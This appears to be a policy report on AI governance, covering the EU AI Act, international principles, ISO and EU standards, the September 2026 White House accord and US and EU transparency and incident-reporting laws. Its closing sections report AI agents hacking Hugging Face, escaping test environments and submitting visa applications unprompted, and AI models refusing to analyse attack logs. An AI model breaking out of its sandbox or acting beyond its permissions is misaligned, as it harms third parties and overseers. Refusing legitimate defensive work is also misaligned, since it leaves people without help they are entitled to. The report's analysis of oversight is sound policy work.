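Unlike ethical guidelines, laws can impose duties and penalties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. For some systems that identify people by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2026, the EU amended the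 Act to postpone the high-risk rules. The Act's requirements are fairly general, so European standards bodies are working out the details.

### UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's Recommendation covers human rights, transparency, fairness and human oversight. Its main practical tool is a readiness assessment, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, skills and infrastructure. UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries on these assessments, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Ghana planned to use its assessment to help write a national AI strategy, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*.

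The assessments are more like consultancy than inspection. India's IT ministry launched the country's report jointly with UNESCO, and a government programme helped develop it, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Government involvement probably makes officials more willing to use the findings and less likely to publish embarrassing ones. Members report periodically on what they have done, but UNESCO can't penalise a country that does nothing. The Recommendation now nominally commits all 194 member states. The United States wasn't a member when UNESCO adopted it, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

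The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019. The original 42 signatories included the United States but not China, Agence Europe reported at the time, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. Governments updated the text in 2024, partly to cover generative AI, and added the passage on overriding and retiring harmful systems. The principles are a recommendation, which is a political commitment by adherents to do their best to implement them. An OECD committee reports on how adherents as a group are doing so, at least every ten years after an initial review, but the text includes no complaints procedure or penalty.

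Adherence to the principles brings one small benefit. It is a condition for joining the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for governments and experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. But a government that has decided to ignore the principles is unlikely to worry about being excluded from a discussion forum.

Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced a binding text. Its framework convention requires parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But a signature only signals an intention, and a state isn't bound until it ratifies. *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl),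 lists the European Union as the only party to have ratified by September 2026.

The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three.

The convention will be binding, but parties will have to apply its rules only to public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the rules or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the rules to companies through the AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. Once the convention is in force, each party will have two years to report to a conference of all the parties. Parties are meant to settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention creates no court or fines.

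### Disagreement over values

In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 AI ethics guidelines from around the world. Five principles came up most often: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same principle meant different things in different documents. The sample included almost no guidelines from African or South American countries, so the apparent consensus was mainly among rich countries and international bodies.

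Adherents to the OECD's principles commit to "democratic values", which helps to explain why China isn't one of them. UNESCO wanted every government to join, so it needed wording that all of them could accept. Its Recommendation still rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this even though its government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. UNESCO has no procedure for finding a country in breach, which makes its principles easier for governments to accept.

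The disagreements don't always divide democracies from autocracies. China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

Research on practitioners has a similar bias towards rich Western countries. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, only nine of which included participants from Asia. One of the nine compared American and Chinese practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. Those answers may instead reflect a different view of what the technology will do, or of which inequalities matter most,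 and a global guideline based on the American concerns would miss that view.

Practitioners and the public can disagree within one country too. In an American survey covered by the review, the public gave more weight than practitioners did to transparency, accountability and privacy.

### Whether guidelines change conduct

The most direct test of whether a code of ethics changes decisions predates the current generation of AI and concerns software in general. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, updated its code of ethics in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to take confidential data home to meet a deadline. They showed the code to about half the participants,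 chosen at random, and told them it was the backbone of their imaginary employer's culture. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. Three limitations weaken this result as evidence against codes. The control group had also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal. The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On a dilemma about the duty to report a problem, 18% of professionals who saw the code chose the second answer, compared with 34% of those who didn't, and even that gap wasn't significant. Participants also only said what they would do, and they might act differently at work.

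Recent news seemed to matter more. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write the cheating software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to do so. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that knowing about the scandal changed anyone's mind, but teaching from real cases would be easy to try.

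Newer research finds more activity but seldom tests its cause. Deng and colleagues report that companies now have more specialist staff and more regular procedures for checking whether a system treats groups unfairly. Early studies often found that teams made such checks by chance or not at all. Australian practitioners traced some of their awareness to their government's voluntary principles, while Europeans more often credited data protection law. Only two of the 161 studies ran a controlled experiment. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how well companies appear to be doing.

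Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. About 77% of survey respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" meant in practice. Staff whose employers had AI principles were more likely to report each responsible practice the survey listed, from protecting data to testing for bias. Having a specific policy on generative AI showed the strongest association. With such a policy, the odds of adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave, were about 14 times as high.

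Smith and colleagues interpret an odds ratio of 14 as meaning that a practice is 14 times more likely, which overstates the effect. If 10% of staff would otherwise do such testing, multiplying the odds by 14 raises the share to about 61%, or six times as many. The policy also may not be what leads to the testing, because a company that already cares about safety is more likely both to write a policy and to run the tests.

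Some software developers now give AI agents instructions that resemble ethical principles. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 files that tell coding agents how to behave and found statements matching Australia's AI ethics principles in 39% of them. The most common theme was accountability, usually as a rule that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Of 95 accountability files studied more closely, 60% required such approval, but only 16% called for a person to inspect the finished work. A developer can approve an action without understanding it, so many of these approvals may provide little oversight.

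The principles are also narrower in the files. None of the 93 files that Gao and colleagues studied for fairness mentioned discrimination or bias. They were mostly about translation and access for people with disabilities. Many of the rules may just be good engineering. For example, a developer who forbids an agent to delete files may only want to avoid losing work. Nobody has tested whether the agents follow these instructions.

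### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist, argued in 2019 that principles alone can't make AI ethical. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but he thought AI development lacked the four things that make those principles work in medicine.

| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims | Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better | Developers answer to employers, whose interests may conflict with users' |
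| Professional duties | A long tradition defines what a good doctor does | Developers come from many fields and share no such tradition |
| Proven methods | Ethics committees and past cases help to turn principles into decisions | Few methods have a record of success |
| Accountability | Patients can sue, and a regulator can end a doctor's career | A developer who breaks a professional code can usually keep working |

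The last difference seems the most important. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but nobody needs to be a member to write software. Mittelstadt's account of medicine is a little flattering, because doctors also work for profit-seeking businesses, and the profession tolerated serious abuses in medical research until governments imposed rules. But that history supports his main point, since medical principles became much more effective once somebody could enforce them.

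Critics go further and say that companies publish principles to look responsible and discourage regulation, which is called "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes scholars' concern that an ethics statement can replace real accountability. In interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), ethics staff at technology companies said they could sometimes get a product changed by appealing to legal compliance or product quality, but these arguments didn't work for many of their other concerns. A principle therefore gives staff more leverage when their managers expect a law to follow.

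### From guideline to law

Defenders of guidelines reply that laws can later build on them. The EU's rule on human oversight is an example. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight". The Commission included oversight in its plans for legislation in February 2020 and in its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The oversight requirement became Article 14 of the Act in 2024, and the Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines.

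The guidelines supplied much of the law's content, but the decision to legislate was political. Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law in July 2019 while seeking to become European Commission president. Without that promise, the guidelines' seven requirements might have remained voluntary.

The OECD's definition of an AI system spread more easily. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in laws or guidance, and SB 53 defines an AI model in very similar words. A shared definition helps companies that operate in several countries, but it doesn't specify their obligations.

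One of the best-known accusations of ethics washing came from a member of the expert group. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of four ethicists among its 52 members, had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in 2019 that the group had dropped the term and softened the list under pressure from industry. The AI Act later banned one of these uses, social scoring. It doesn't cover another, autonomous weapons, because it excludes military AI. It also doesn't ban a third, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

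## Industry standards and voluntary commitments

Laws on technology often leave the details to technical standards, as the AI Act does with human oversight. Companies do much of the standards writing because they employ most of the experts. They also make voluntary commitments outside the standards bodies, most prominently in an accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

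### From proposal to certificate

Many international standards on AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each has one vote. They send experts to draft the standards, and many of these experts work for companies.

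A member of an ISO committee proposes a standard, and the project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting agree and a handful of members promise to supply experts. A working group writes a draft and revises it in response to the committee's comments. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the group makes technical changes after that, members vote again. ISO then publishes the standard and sells copies. The process usually takes about three years.

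A company that wants a certificate for an ISO standard hires a certification body, because ISO doesn't certify anyone itself. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows them. Once the company has corrected any serious failings, it gets a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

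### How a voluntary standard gains force

In the European Union, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption starts when the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show the authorities that it meets the requirements. Most companies prefer to follow the standard, so its drafters decide much of what the law means in practice. In 2024, the EU's top court accepted that harmonised standards are part of EU law and ruled that the public should have free access to four of them, mostly on toy safety.

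Governments can also require companies to meet a standard if they want government contracts. The US Defense Department, for example, has begun to require contractors that handle sensitive information to show that they meet a federal cybersecurity standard.

Insurers have promoted standards since the 1890s, when they paid for the tests of electrical equipment that led to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety organisation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying something similar with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it links to insurance. An insurer with a lax standard pays more claims, so it has a reason to be rigorous that an ordinary certifier lacks. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because the insurer pays nothing beyond the policy limit.

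Standards also carry weight in negligence suits, as the NIH Guidelines probably would have. Following a standard helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee success. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

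AI companies may soon face this kind of argument. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its AI's hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence. A developer that skipped a precaution its competitors had all promised to take would be in a weaker position in such a case, even if those promises were voluntary.

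### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies the omission. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certification covers.

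The certificate Anthropic obtained in January 2025 is evidence that the company has a working system for managing AI risks. The standard doesn't prescribe a test for dangerous abilities or define an unacceptable level of risk, so the certificate isn't evidence about any particular model. Two developers could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model and both keep their certificates, provided each followed its own procedure.

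### What a standard for testing a frontier model would need

A test standard would have to specify what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the company to decide. The rules in the last column below are only examples.

| What the standard must specify | Why results differ without it | A possible rule for biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A model may help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all | A biology graduate working alone, with a limited budget |
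| Test conditions | Tools, time and the number of attempts all affect the score | Protections switched off, web search available, 300 attempts at each task |
| Effort to draw out abilities | A basic prompt can miss what a skilled tester would find | Specialists spend six weeks and may retrain the model |
| Pass mark | The same score can look reassuring or alarming | Graduates with the model do no better than a set margin above those without it |

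The number of attempts strongly affects whether a test detects a dangerous capability. If a model completes a dangerous task 5% of the time, a tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.95 to the tenth power). With a hundred attempts, the chance falls below 1%. To be 95% confident that the success rate is under 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a single success. Even then, the result applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used. In the first joint test, different instructions were enough to make the American and British scores differ.

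Engineers can probably agree on test conditions. A pass mark is harder to agree on because someone must decide how much extra risk of a biological attack the public should accept in return for a useful product, and a standards committee has no special authority to make that decision.

### The European standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee missed the April 2025 deadline. One difficulty was that the committee couldn't just adopt ISO's work, because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

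The first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the rest. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public vote could skip the separate final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves months but removes a chance for national bodies and civil society groups to object.

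The missing standards were a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules, which now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission still has to assess each finished standard before listing it. If the standards are inadequate, it can write its own "common specifications".

These standards are for high-risk uses and won't cover how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. For now, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the EU's Code of Practice, a separate document that many have signed.

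### CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for companies. In January 2026, CAISI issued a draft guide to automated tests of language models, covering how to choose a test, run it and report the results. In February, it began work on standards for AI agents. Both should make test results easier to compare, but neither sets a passing score.

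Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how its members test for biological and cyber risks, set thresholds and use outside assessors. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. That agreement may be the Forum's most useful work, since an attack that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. The Forum doesn't certify models or discipline members.

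### The White House accord

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly pitched an agreement at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

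President Trump signed it on 29 September with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers:

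- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or getting into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
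- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Banks have organised their risk management in a similar way for years. The arrangement makes it harder for a product team to hide a problem, because the board can learn of it through more than one channel. But the auditor reports to the company's own directors, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of them.

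Trump expected the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies share an interest in preventing a disaster that would bring regulation on them all. But they would need to see each other's results to act on that interest, as nuclear operators do in INPO, and none of the four layers provides for that.

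The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce some voluntary commitments. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has long used it against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. It could try the same with a company that advertised an independent audit but never had one. This approach would not work against a company that had the audit it advertised, even if the audit was weak.

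#### Supervision since September

On the day of the signing, Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI in general (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It isn't clear whether this is the group he meant. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and its members include the vice president, the defence secretary and the FTC's chairman. The members are government officials or people close to the administration, such as the former White House adviser David Sacks, so the force isn't an independent supervisor. The Straits Times noted that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

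The force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents, but did not say what would happen to a company that reported late.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and set up a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches and hacks. The meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work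 with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | December 2026 |
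| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Convene the board committee to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

The roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company must also hire an auditor a month before its standards are due, which is odd because the auditor would check those standards. A careful auditor could use that month to tell the company that its draft standards were too vague to audit, but a less careful one could help write them and then assess its own work.

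In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and disclosure. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. The average score was a little over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting model weights. Some of those 11 may have good security that they don't discuss, so the study measured openness as much as conduct. Because the commitments had no deadline or agreed form of proof, outsiders couldn't tell which companies had kept them.

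### Who should write the standards

The best argument for letting companies lead is that they know how their systems fail. An official who has never run a large training job may write a rule that sounds strict but is easy to satisfy. Governments could hire or train people with that experience, and CAISI has some, but developers will see new problems first because they have the models first.

Companies can also move faster than international standards bodies. If ISO's members had proposed a test standard in late 2023, it would be coming out about now, and it would have been written for models that could do little work on their own. A small group of developers can issue guidance within months, and AIUC-1 includes new tests every quarter. But moving faster leaves less time to consult people outside the industry.

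Standards can cross borders more easily than laws. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a good ISO standard could shape law in countries that did not help write it. This advantage applies mainly to standards from formal bodies such as ISO, where Chinese experts also sit, and much less to the White House accord, whose signatories are all American.

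Critics expect companies to write requirements they already meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the members of the European AI committee represented companies or consultancies. Formal committees have some protection against this, since national bodies vote and anyone can comment on a draft, but a small charity can rarely pay someone to attend meetings for three years. Publicly funding independent experts would be a cheap remedy.

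Standards can also keep smaller firms out of the market. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an expensive assurance process would exclude some of them and leave gaps in oversight. This is less of a problem for frontier models, because companies that can afford to train them can also afford an audit. It becomes serious when a large customer demands the same certificate from a ten-person firm that adapts another company's model.

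Good experimental evidence from another industry supports the objection about companies judging themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under this system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

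Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor paid directly by a developer has a financial interest in keeping the client, so it doesn't fully meet the usual definition of an independent evaluator. CAISI could instead assign the auditors, and the companies could pay into a shared fund. This wouldn't require the government to test models itself.

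### Auditing without an agreed measure

Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. The researchers in Gujarat could catch a false report because the law limited emissions and a second team could sample the same chimney. Most dangerous abilities of AI models have no agreed limit, and two competent teams can get different results when testing for them.

Desai identifies a related gap in the accord, which doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably be good for its business, but the criticism is still right.

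An audit can still be useful when it checks facts. Suppose a developer intends to monitor every session in which its staff use an unreleased model, and the auditor finds that 8% of sessions went unmonitored. The auditor doesn't need a theory of AI safety to conclude that this control isn't "operating as intended". But if the developer intended to monitor only one session in ten, and did, the same auditor would have to report that the control worked. Because the accord lets each company decide what it intends, its audits can catch carelessness and broken promises, but not a standard that was too low to begin with.

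Publishing the criteria would let customers and regulators see if one company monitors everything and another monitors only a tenth, and ask why. Desai also wants reports to state their scope, limits and any important findings, so that readers don't mistake a clean report on one control for an endorsement of the model.

Judging by the history of accounting, audits can come before agreement on what to measure. Price Waterhouse certified US Steel's accounts for 1902, decades before American companies had a common set of accounting principles. Investors could compare published accounts and complain about the differences, and in 1934 Congress created a regulator with power over how listed companies reported. AI auditing could develop the same way, but under the accord the auditors report to the board, whereas US Steel sent its audited accounts to its shareholders.

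## Transparency requirements

Transparency laws require developers to tell the public and regulators how they manage their models' risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required disclosures from developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so their effect depends on someone reading the disclosures and acting on them.

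### Who receives what

Members of the public, including journalists and customers, can compare what a company promised with what it did. A regulator can see details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, ask further questions and seek penalties. An independent evaluator needs access to the model itself, because a description of a test is not enough to check its result.

| | Public | Regulator | Independent evaluator |
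|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text with redactions in California and New York, a summary in the EU | Unredacted text in the EU | No special access |
| System card | Available by release day in California and New York | A longer "model report" in the EU | Can have its findings attached to the EU report |
| Periodic risk report | Nothing | Summaries every three months in the two states, updated model reports every six months in the EU | Nothing |
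| Incident report | Anonymous annual summaries in the two states | The report itself | Nothing |
| Confidential files | Nothing | Details of the model's design and tests, if EU officials ask | In the EU, the model itself, including a version with few protections |

European disclosures go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act.

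The quarterly summaries in California and New York cover the risks from a developer's own use of its models. They may be the only information anyone outside the company gets about a model it hasn't released. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

The EU Code gives outside evaluators much more than the state laws do. Signatories promise free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest protections, and to any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators and, except in unusual cases, not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The state laws only require a large developer to describe how much it involved outside evaluators, and a developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying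 so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. New York copied this rule. Neither law requires developers to routinely send the full version to the state. In the EU, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval, so an official can check whether a company removed a genuine secret or embarrassing information, which would normally take a lawsuit in California.

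### The three laws compared

New York's legislature passed a rather different RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and lawmakers agreed to change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). They brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

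| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models that developers build, offer or run in New York | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
| What they publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage risk |
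| Deadline for framework changes | 30 days to publish, with a justification | The same | Five business days to tell the AI Office, with a changelog |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
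| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |

The EU rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026, and older models have until August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

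For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation in California and $300 million in Europe. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but the civil penalties in the two state laws apply only to large developers.

Both states can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because the laws list the subjects a framework must cover and leave most of the content to them.

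New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services, and large developers share the cost of running it. They must also tell the office who owns them. The office can write further reporting rules, so it could require developers to send it their frameworks directly. Its opportunity to do so depends partly on the federal government. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that the Act conflicts with the Trump administration's push for one national law. As of October 2026, the New York code still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

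### If a model's weights were stolen

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code discovers on 1 February 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt. Four weeks later, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer learns of the injury on 1 March.

| Date | What the law requires | What the public learns |
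|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The developer discovers the theft, and the EU deadline starts to run | Nothing |
| 6 February | First report to the AI Office | Nothing |
| 4 March | Report to New York's new office | Nothing |
| 6 March | Update to the AI Office, and another at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident | Nothing |
| 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
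| January 2028 | Annual reports from California and New York | Combined information about incidents, without company names |

If the developer found that more people were in imminent danger, both states would give it 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The EU would also expect a final report within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident.

The two states require nothing in February because they count a theft as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This seems a serious mistake. The developer can't get a copied file back, so the most useful time to warn the authorities is before anyone uses it. The condition spares companies from reporting every minor intrusion, but lawmakers could have done that by requiring reports only when someone copies the weights.

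New York's original bill came closer to this. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the bill covered any theft of model weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced that condition with California's, which requires injury.

The public would learn very little from any of these laws, and nothing for almost a year. Faster publication is possible, as under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, which gave listed companies four business days to tell investors about a hack after deciding it was material. A similar rule for stolen model weights could let the authorities delay publication while they tried to catch the thieves.

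### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face reported a security breach in mid-July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI said the AI had acted on its own and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

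More details emerged over the next five weeks. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in, which happened on the weekend of 11 July (James, 24 July 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). Meanwhile, Hugging Face had been investigating with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs. The FBI declined to comment, and others asked OpenAI for more detail (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

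OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the report showed that OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the breach. Its models were already using security flaws to get out of their test environments, and the company either didn't notice or didn't respond. The public learned this, probably the most important fact for judging OpenAI's safety practices, more than six weeks after the breach.

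SB 53 didn't clearly require a report of the July incident. Most of its categories of reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July incident met those conditions.

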